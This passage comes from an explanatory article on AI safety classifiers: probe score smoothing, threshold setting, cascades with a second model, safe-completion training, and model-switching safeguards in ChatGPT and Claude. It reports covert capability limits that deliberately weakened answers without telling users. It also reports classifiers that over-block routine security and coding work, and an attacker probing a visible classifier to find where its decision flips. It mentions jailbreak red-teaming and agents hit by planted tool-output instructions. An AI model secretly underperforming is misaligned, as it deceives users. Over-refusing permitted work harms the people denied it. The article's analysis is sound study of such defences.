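where the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. A token with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The shared paragraph then hardly matters as long as the probe gives it a low score. In a harmless exchange, a single high average gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages the kind of error that would stop a harmless answer.

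Cunningham and colleagues trained probes without smoothing, weighting or both to see how much each mattered. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get round the safeguards. The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting missed the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and the probe with both did best. Windows of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or much longer ones. Because every probe had the same refusal rate, smoothing led to more attacks being caught, but an operator could instead raise the threshold and refuse fewer harmless requests.

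In production, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system decides whether to refuse based on a weighted combination of their scores. Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system makes decisions without enforcing them. It flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with a published refusal rate of 0.38% for the earlier system. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens and every flag were an independent error, that would be one error in about four million tokens.

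The comparison with 0.38% exaggerates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs without a probe refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, though they took far more compute to run. These systems protected different Claude models, so small differences in their refusal rates may mean little. The test with and without smoothing is much better evidence for smoothing than the production rates are.

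The lower refusal rate did not weaken security. Paid testers found one serious way to bypass the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt earlier design.

### What each rule costs in released text

Cunningham and colleagues also tried training a probe on the highest smoothed score so far. It performed worse than their weighted method, and they note that with a maximum, only the highest-scoring token affects what the probe learns. Stopping an answer when the maximum crosses a threshold is the same as stopping the first time the smoothed score crosses it. Because the maximum never falls, it preserves a stray high score that an average would dilute.

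The next table compares the rules on invented raw scores. Harmless text scores −4, and an answer stops when the relevant score rises above 0. The moving average uses α = 2/17, a common equivalent of a 16-token window.

| Rule | One stray token at 10 | Two stray tokens at 10 | Harmful text scoring 4 throughout | Harmful text alternating between 6 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing, or maximum | stops | stops | stops at token 1 | stops at token 1 |
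| Two crossings in a row | continues | stops | stops at token 2 | never stops |
| Mean of 16 tokens | continues | continues | stops at token 9 | stops at token 11 |
| Moving average | continues | continues | stops at token 6 | stops at token 9 |

Debouncing delays the decision by one token but fails if the score keeps dipping below the threshold. Averaging handles those dips and short clumps of errors, but the delay here is five to ten tokens, or a few English words. Whether that matters depends on the harm. Instructions for making a weapon take many sentences, so a few more words are of little use to anyone, but an insult or someone's phone number can be complete before the average crosses the threshold.

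The guard can also check less often. *PGuard* can score every tenth token, which delays a stop by at most nine tokens. With the invented error rate of one in 10,000, checking 200 times instead of 2,000 cuts the chance of a false stop from 18% to 2% if errors are independent. But if a typical error lasts for 50 tokens, checking every tenth token won't avoid it.

Raising the threshold can delay a flag by more tokens than any of these rules does. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, tested the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard at two thresholds, one that flagged at most 5% of harmless answers and one that flagged at most 1%. At 5%, the model caught 84.7% of harmful answers, typically 7 tokens after the harm began. At 1%, it caught 61.0%, typically after 17 tokens. The stricter limit depends on few cases, since 1% of the 1,703 harmless answers is 17.

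### Setting a threshold for the whole answer

Zibakhsh and colleagues set their limits for whole answers because an error rate per token is a poor guide to how many users will have an answer blocked. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method with a statistical guarantee. It counts a harmless answer as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at least once, however long the answer is.

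The operator first collects *n* harmless answers and runs the guard over each one from beginning to end. For a target false-alarm rate ε, the operator then picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(answers stopped + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

With 1,000 answers and a target of 1%, the threshold may stop at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 answers, a threshold fails the test even if it stops none, so the operator needs more data or a looser target. The method makes no assumption about how errors clump within an answer, because it uses complete answers.

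The guarantee holds only if future answers come from the same source as the collected ones. If a new version of the chatbot writes answers twice as long, each answer has more chances to cross the threshold, and the operator has to repeat the procedure. The guarantee is also an average over the sets of answers that the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that stops too many answers. A stricter variant limits that risk but usually misses more harmful answers.

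*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) gives an example of an unlucky set. The threshold was meant to let only 1% of harmless videos trigger the guard, but in one test 3.5% did (uncertainty range 1.4% to 8.7%). The threshold was based on only 112 videos, so the 1% target allowed no false alarms among them, and the threshold depended heavily on the single highest-scoring video. No harmless video was cut off, because a second check cleared every segment the guard had flagged.

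The share of harmful answers the threshold catches still depends on the classifier. In one of Schirmer and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained to judge unfinished answers caught nearly all the harmful ones. In another, on conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, a general-purpose guard caught fewer than 80% even when the operator tolerated many false alarms. The simple threshold raised alarms earlier than a more elaborate statistical test that used the same scores.

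### Looking ahead before stopping

Hysteresis has little use here, because once an answer is cut off, there are no new scores that could end the restriction. The stop is final and the user can only ask again, so any extra checking has to happen before it.

Wang and colleagues add a second check to their streaming guard. When the guard flags a token, a copy of it with extra training predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The chatbot keeps writing during the second check, so there is little delay, but a harmful answer also keeps growing until the check is finished.

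They tested this on sensitive but harmless prompts, with GPT-4o writing the answers. The smallest streaming Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked 28.4% on average, and the new system blocked 7.2%. Without the lookahead, the new system blocked 28.7%, so the lookahead accounts for the whole improvement. Adding it hardly weakened the system against attacks, which succeeded 12.5% of the time with it and 12.0% without it. The prompts were chosen to confuse guards, so these rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. The largest streaming Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked only 11.4%, but it let more attacks through than the smallest one.

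Kavumba and colleagues use lookahead for a different purpose, to stop harmful answers sooner. To train their guard, they had four language models each write four continuations of every partial answer. A separate classifier scored all 16 for harm, and they trained the guard to predict the average score. If 12 continuations are clearly harmful and four are clearly harmless, the target is 0.75, even if the partial answer contains nothing harmful yet.

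The resulting guard also uses the two-token rule. On the same 813 harmful answers that the Qwen team used, it stopped 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence and missed 4.9%. The largest streaming Qwen3Guard stopped 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, so the new guard's earlier stops did not come from flagging more answers overall. But the classifier that scored the continuations was a Qwen3Guard model, so the new guard may have learned some of its mistakes. Stopping on a forecast also makes errors harder to find, since nobody sees what the rest of the answer would have been.

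### Answers that disappear

Some systems that cut off an answer also remove the words already on the screen. In February 2023, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in which the chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, then the list vanished and a short apology replaced it. The user sees a decision reverse, although the filter's score may have crossed its threshold only once. Removing the text also can't undo anything the user has already read or copied.

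*SentGuard* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. The guard checks each sentence while the chatbot writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. This causes a short delay of at least half a second if the model writes 50 tokens a second and a sentence has 25.

Checking by the sentence also reduces the chances for error. A 2,000-token answer has about 80 25-token sentences, so the guard makes 80 decisions instead of 2,000. A guard that would flag an answer at the word "overdose" may allow it after reading the rest of the sentence. If it still misjudges the sentence, it stops a harmless answer as before, but the user never sees text appear and then vanish.

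The same delay would make up for most of the slower reaction that averaging causes. If the display stays 25 tokens behind the model, a guard that needs nine tokens to react can stop a harmful passage before any of it reaches the screen. An operator who can accept half a second of delay can therefore use a smoother score without releasing more harmful text.

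## Gemini's misuse probes, with two thresholds and a second check between them

Even when a guard's score is smooth, the operator still has to choose a threshold. The best threshold depends on how likely the content is to be prohibited and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose that a classifier gives a request a probability *p* of being prohibited. Let *C*FP be the cost of a false positive and *C*FN the cost of a false negative. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*FP, and allowing it has an expected cost of *pC*FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

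*p* > *C*FP / (*C*FP + *C*FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The operator should then block even a request that has a 94% chance of being acceptable.

The rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the requests it scores at 0.05 are prohibited, and likewise for other scores. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public collections and found all six overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which adds no randomness despite its name. It divides the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a constant estimated from labelled examples, and a constant above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%.

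The least overconfident model needed its log-odds divided by 2.7. A a request it scores at 0.5% has log-odds of −5.3, which the division changes to −2.0, or a probability of 12%. An operator with a 5% threshold would allow this request on the raw figure and block it on the corrected one. Hu reports that the correction changed no decisions, but this is because the models flagged content at 50%, the one point that temperature scaling doesn't move.

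Calibration also depends on how common prohibited content is. About half of Hu's items were harmful. If only 1% of an operator's traffic is harmful, and the requests otherwise resemble the test items, a score of 50% calibrated on Hu's mix corresponds to a real probability of about 1%. To block at a real probability of 5%, the operator would need a threshold of about 84% on that scale.

Accurate classifiers can be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the strongest guards at sorting safe from unsafe content, but its confidence was less reliable than a new competitor's, and it more often made errors with over 90% confidence.

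Some services let each application set its own thresholds. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* shows developers how to set one for each category, with an example that blocks sexual content at 0.1 and attempts to bypass safeguards at 0.3. Mistral chose its default thresholds for their performance on an internal test set, so a score of 0.1 doesn't necessarily mean a 10% chance of a violation. Like OpenAI, Mistral warns that custom policies may need recalibration as the model improves. Developers can also choose to block requests whenever the moderation service fails. If they do, an outage can flip the decision on a harmless request from allow to block.

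### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

Many operators can't put a number on the harm of a miss, but they can choose a threshold that flags a fixed share of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they set each probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The classifier then only has to rank requests well, and its probabilities don't have to be accurate. But the threshold still implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If it falls where the real probability of a violation is 20%, the operator is treating a miss as four times as bad.

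The operator also needs enough harmless examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number for 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most α:

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

That is 59 independent examples for a 5% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. Like Schirmer and colleagues' guarantee, this one fails if later traffic differs from the examples. Gao tested monitors on an AI agent that had read malicious instructions planted in its tools' output. Two thresholds meant to cause false alarms on at most 10% of tasks caused them on 18.7% and 20.0% of new tasks.

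Another of Gao's monitors ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time. But at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks that contained an unsafe attempt. A monitor can therefore rank attempts well overall and still catch nothing at the strict threshold an operator needs.

### The Gemini probe

Google DeepMind set thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks by using a simplified weighting of how serious each kind of error is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The team tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced. Like Anthropic's probe, theirs uses the chatbot's own activations, but it judges the user's prompt instead of the answer.

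The probe takes activations from a layer halfway through the model. A small network turns each token's activations into a value and a weight, and the probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens. The highest average becomes the prompt's score, which keeps a short harmful request from being diluted in a very long prompt. A simple linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks placed among large amounts of code, while this probe missed 3%.

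To compare classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combined three kinds of error into one number. Their published results match the formula

*E* = (50*A* + 2*H* + 5*M*) / 57,

where *A* is the average share of ordinary requests wrongly flagged, *H* is the same for harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and *M* is the average share of attacks missed. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier by giving it written instructions. It had an *A* of 0.5%, an *H* of 16.9% and an *M* of 11.5%, which makes *E* about 2%. A weighted error of 2% can therefore mean missing one attack in nine.

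The weights count the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests, *A*, ten times as heavily as the miss rate, *M*. Because ordinary requests far outnumber attacks, one missed attack still counts more than one false alarm. Suppose that 1,000 requests in a million are attacks. A one-point rise in *A* then adds 9,990 false alarms, and a ten-point rise in *M* adds 100 missed attacks. The weights make these equally bad, so one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms. By the cost formula, the probe should flag any request with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack.

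Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set. For a typical design, this made the test error only 0.3 percentage points lower than the median seed's. The design mattered more, with a median error of 2.5% for the best design and 6.4% for the linear probe. But the seed had a large effect on a few designs. One had a median error of 7.6% and a lowest error of 2.2%, while the version chosen on the validation set had an error of 4.5%. These are total errors, so two versions with the same error may still disagree about particular prompts, as the toxicity classifiers did.

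### Asking a second model

Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with a language model in a cascade, in which a cheap classifier passes selected cases to a more expensive one. The rule for a probe score *s* has two thresholds:

- allow the request if *s* ≤ τ₁;
- block it if *s* ≥ τ₂;
- otherwise, let the language model decide.

A cascade can be more accurate than either of its parts if they are good at different cases. Here are some invented error rates:

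| Requests | Probe | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 92% with a very low or very high probe score | 1% | 2% |
| 8% with a score in the middle | 30% | 15% |
| All requests | 3.3% | 3.0% |

If the probe decides the first group and the language model the second, the error rate is 2.1%.

In the tests, the chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash had 2.04%. Passing about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. At 8%, the cost should be about one twelfth. An appendix puts the share of requests passed to Flash at about 3%, which would nearly explain the difference. Those requests may also have been shorter than average.

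The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also found the best operating point by plotting results for many thresholds on the test data, which can make its results look better than they would be on new data, although they think the effect is harmless because they varied only one parameter.

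A cascade helps only if the first classifier's errors tend to have middling scores. Hu tested this by setting aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, as if for human review. For Gemma 2 9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo 2 7B, it fell only from 32% to 25%, even though OLMo was the best calibrated of the five models Hu ranked. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that passing on uncertain cases will work.

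An attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the second model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as stories, the chosen probe alone missed 42% of them and Flash alone missed 21%. The cascade can catch an attack that the probe alone misses only if the probe scores it above τ₁.

### Why the middle zone is not a dead band

The cascade runs a second check on any prompt that scores between the two thresholds, so it doesn't need a stored decision. It can therefore help with the first message of a new conversation, when hysteresis has no earlier decision to keep.

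The edges of the zone can still cause flips. If rewording a prompt moves its score from just below τ₁ to just above, the system asks the second model instead of allowing the request directly. The user notices only if the second model blocks it. Suppose that half of a prompt's rewordings fall on each side of an edge, and that the second model blocks with a fixed probability on each try. Two tries then disagree this often:

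| Chance that the second model blocks | Score at τ₁ | Score well inside the zone | Score at τ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| 95% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

At a single threshold, the figure would be 50%. The cascade does much better at both edges if the second model almost always allows prompts near τ₁ and almost always blocks those near τ₂. An operator can get closer to this by moving the thresholds apart, but the second model then has to check more prompts.

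If the second model has a 50% chance of blocking each prompt in the zone, the cascade makes decisions less stable, because verdicts become random even for prompts that a single threshold would have decided consistently. The operator could take the majority of five verdicts on each of these prompts. If the zone holds 8% of traffic, this would take 40% as many calls as checking every request once, but voting does little for prompts whose chance of being blocked is close to 50%.

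Kramár and colleagues ran Flash once at temperature 0, so their results don't show how often its decisions would change if the run were repeated. They also tested nine versions of its instructions. Changing the instructions traded misses for false alarms, and no version had fewer of both than the original. In Hu's tests, rewording the policy changed whether a model leaned towards false alarms or misses in 1 of 12 combinations of model and test collection. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" changed this in 4 of the 12. Editing the second model's instructions may therefore flip decisions throughout the middle zone even if τ₁ and τ₂ stay the same.

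The second model can also be consistently wrong. Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless single questions about security and 20% of harmless conversations about it, compared with 7% and 11% for the chosen probe. Such prompts seem especially likely to land in the middle zone because they resemble attacks, so the more expensive second check may be less accurate than the probe for people who do legitimate security work.

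Kramár and colleagues also considered choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, which would let an operator hit an exact budget. The same prompt could then be judged by different thresholds on different tries, and an attacker could resend it until the more lenient pair came up. They show that the policy with the lowest error can always use one fixed pair.

### Scores for different levels of strictness

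An operator can use a classifier that grades how serious the content is instead of adding a second model. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one to give a risk score from 0 to 100 and divided the scale into five 20-point levels, from benign to extreme. A strict platform blocks content that scores 20 or more, a moderate one uses 40 and a loose one uses 60. The first two therefore block a request that scores 45 and the third allows it because their policies differ, not because of noise.

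Ding and colleagues had people grade the severity of 4,000 items, so that they could test guards at each level of strictness. These are F1 scores on the 2,000 prompts:

| Guard | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, tuned thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

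FlexGuard has a large advantage under loose rules but almost none under strict ones. On public datasets with a single fixed standard, it averaged 84.0 on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard in loose mode.

The comparison may also favour FlexGuard. A language model drafted the test labels, which people then corrected, and a language model also supplied FlexGuard's training scores. The two were probably the same model, because before any adjustment both matched human judgments on exactly 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers. All the data were in English.

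Borderline inputs can still flip when a model gives a severity score. On a moderate platform, content that scores 39 on one try and 41 on the next gets two different decisions. FlexGuard writes out its reasoning before giving a score, and Ding and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 1, so its scores may well vary between runs. They report average accuracy over three runs, which doesn't show how many items crossed the threshold from one run to another. The cost formula also doesn't apply directly to these scores, because they measure severity and the formula needs the probability of a violation.

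### How current guards err

All of these methods depend on how often the guard is wrong in each direction. In *TRACE*, a test from August 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, finished answers and the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Most leaned strongly towards one kind of error. These were the most balanced:

| Guard | Material | Harmful content missed | Safe content wrongly blocked |
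|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | Prompts | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Finished answers | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Reasoning | 13.7% | 15.8% |

When harmful content is rare, even a guard with similar error rates on harmful and safe prompts produces mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a guard with PolyGuard's error rates flags about 90 of them and about 900 safe ones. An operator who blocks every flagged prompt will annoy far more people than one who uses the guard to select prompts for a better check.

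Whether a guard model tends to block too much or miss too much can also depend on the test. Wu and colleagues found that Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked far more than they missed. In Hu's tests, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma model missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Operators therefore need to measure both errors on their own traffic.

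Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* recommends choosing a guard that favours the less harmful kind of error. It suggests permissive guards for social platforms and creative tools, and restrictive ones for medical products and child safety. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which produces some of the guards.

### Varying the detail of the answer

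A chatbot, unlike a filter, can give part of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. In one example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused when a slightly blunter prompt asked for the same information.

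With safe-completion training, the model can answer directly, give general information without practical details, or refuse and suggest something safer. Two graders score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness *h* and one for safety *s*, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1, a safe overview 0.6 and a bare refusal 0.1. The overview and the refusal are perfectly safe, so their total scores equal their helpfulness. The full answer's total score equals its safety score, so it scores highest if its safety is above 0.6, and otherwise the overview does. The model still has a switching point, but when a small change in the request crosses it, the user loses some detail instead of the whole answer. A hard line remains for users who state a clear intention to cause harm, and the model should refuse to give them even general information.

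Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and made little difference to safety otherwise. It also made the safe answers more helpful, and for malicious prompts the gain was more than one point on a four-point scale. Answers to malicious requests about illegal activity were slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

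People rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

The remaining failures also seem less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so the method can't account for the whole improvement.

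The study doesn't show whether decisions became steadier. Yuan and colleagues collected four answers to each prompt but reported averages, which can hide a prompt that gets two overviews and two refusals. A third kind of answer also creates more ways to flip. Larsen's flip rate was highest when partial answers counted as a separate category. Safe-completion training could therefore increase the number of flips while making most of them less important.

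*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's existing line between answering and refusing, and changes only the refusals, so that they explain the problem and offer an alternative. The decision on a borderline request can flip as often as before, but the user gets something useful either way.

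## Switching models in mid-conversation, in ChatGPT and Claude

Safe-completion training changes what one model writes. A company can also have a different model answer a sensitive request, but then it has to decide how long that model keeps answering. OpenAI chose to switch models in ChatGPT one message at a time. In Claude, Anthropic uses a weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

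### ChatGPT's safety routing

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*). Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer. OpenAI said its tests showed that they also follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better.

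OpenAI was under pressure to act. Bellan (2025) reported in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that some ChatGPT models had gone along with users' delusions. The company also faced a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

Testing began in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained at the time that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That category is much wider than acute distress. Turley said that the system decided message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

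ChatGPT didn't notify users of a switch unless they asked. According to the news site The Decoder, a user called Lex examined the routing and found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety, as did questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness. Messages that might be asking for something illegal seemed to go to another model, gpt-5-a-t-mini. Other users saw similar results, but tests like these can't show how much ordinary traffic the router diverted.

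Many of the complaints came from paying customers. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater", because ChatGPT could override the user's choice without notice. Users also couldn't turn the routing off. An off switch would have solved that problem, but people in distress could have used it too. A visible notice would have addressed the complaint about secrecy without that drawback.

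Turley said how long a switch lasts, but not how the router decides. A router that switches "per message" could still read earlier messages. OpenAI had already described a router that chose between models based on the context of the conversation, so an alarming message could affect the choice several messages later.

By late 2026, users could no longer choose some of the models they had wanted to keep. GPT-4o, for example, left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It is unclear whether OpenAI still runs the safety router in the form Turley described. ChatGPT also switches models for reasons unrelated to safety. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, from March 2026, paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini instead. A user who notices a change in the answers therefore can't conclude that a safety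 check caused it.

### Claude's fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations, but has extra safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. While OpenAI wanted a model that would handle a delicate conversation better, Anthropic wanted one less useful to an attacker. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was still far better for the user than a refusal.

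Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current procedure for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. On every request, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and Claude's memory of the user. If they block a request, Claude reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.

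The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back to Fable, which they can do at any time. Switching back may not help, because the text that triggered the check is still in the conversation, and a chatbot normally receives the earlier messages again with each new one. If the third message caused the fallback, it is sent again with the fourth, so even a plain "thanks" could trigger another fallback.

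Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before trying again. Editing it may not be enough if the trigger was a file or search result the user didn't write. Starting a new conversation removes most of the old text, but the checks also cover memory, which can carry information between conversations.

If Claude returned to Fable automatically after every answer, it might block one follow-up after another. Each switch also costs extra, because a service usually stores its processing of the conversation so far and a different model can't reuse that work. Anthropic gives customers a credit to cover this cost when a request falls back.

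The subject of a request now determines which Opus model answers it. Biology requests to Fable go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the newer Opus models also have fallbacks, with the same notice, and that the user again has to switch back manually. If the checks work as intended, a virology question that could serve either research or a weapon ends up with Opus 5 whether the user starts on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or Opus 5.

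Users can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or manually send it to a weaker model. Claude blocks attempts to extract its private reasoning without switching to another model. Fable 5.2 keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organizations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos.

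### Hidden and visible safeguards

Anthropic at first made Claude Fable 5's answers to some requests deliberately less effective without telling users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph about this in the model's 319-page system card, the document that sets out its safety tests. The limits applied when a user asked for help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

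Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, was appalled that he could lose access to the best models for his work without being told. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would make these safeguards visible. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

One reason to hide a fallback, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), is that a visible one lets attackers see exactly which requests trigger the classifier. Suppose an attacker has a harmless version of a prompt and a blocked one, with 100 small steps of rewording between them. The attacker can find the point where the decision changes in about seven tries by always testing the middle of the remaining range. If the system secretly weakens its answers instead, the attacker has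 to judge each time whether an answer is worse than it should be. The company can then restrict a narrower range of requests and affect fewer honest users.

Mowshowitz still thinks that hiding the safeguards was a serious mistake. He argues that if 3% of requests come from people who worry about secret sabotage, that does more damage than a visible fallback on 0.3% of requests, ten times the rate Anthropic had estimated. The 3% and 0.3% are illustrative figures. The worry is reasonable because a model's answers vary in quality anyway, so a user who gets a poor answer on Monday and a good one on Tuesday can't tell whether chance or a safeguard that fired only once was responsible.

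To discourage attackers from probing its visible safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output if the block concerns biology, AI development or copying the model. According to Anthropic, these are the subjects where its false-positive rates are lowest. A user can still be charged for a harmless request that the classifier blocks by mistake.

### Ordinary work and confused evaluators

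Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that this figure counts justified blocks as well as mistakes, so it is only an upper limit on false positives. It is also an average over all users, and people in the affected fields had a very different experience.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted routine defensive work, such as incident response and basic forensics. Even Mowshowitz, who mostly defended the safeguards, couldn't ask Fable about its own system card. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

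Model switching during coding got worse before it improved. On June 12, after Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, the US government applied export controls to the model and Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the version restored on July 1 had a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A debugging question that Fable would have answered in June could therefore be answered by Opus in July.

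Independent testers had trouble telling which model they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to separate Opus's work from Fable's. Developers who connected to Fable directly got a refusal instead of a switch, unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

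On some subjects, the score depended heavily on how testers handled blocked questions. Vals AI, an evaluation company, tested Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when Opus answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure, so Opus must have correctly answered about 38% of all the questions. On the company's overall index, the same choice changed the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the effect can almost disappear in an average over many subjects.

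On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone, 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus, and 22.0% overall. These rates are consistent only if about 15% of tasks were diverted, but the article reports that Fable refused about 35%, so the figures probably don't all cover the same set of tasks. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure how much the fallback lowered the pass rate.

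Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, each with a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of the gap. But Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where an earlier version of the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, although cybersecurity is not among the areas paddo lists.

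According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promised that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his customers wanted to depend less on Claude. Part of the reduction in cybersecurity came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some requests that the old rules covered are no longer violations.

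### What the biology update changed

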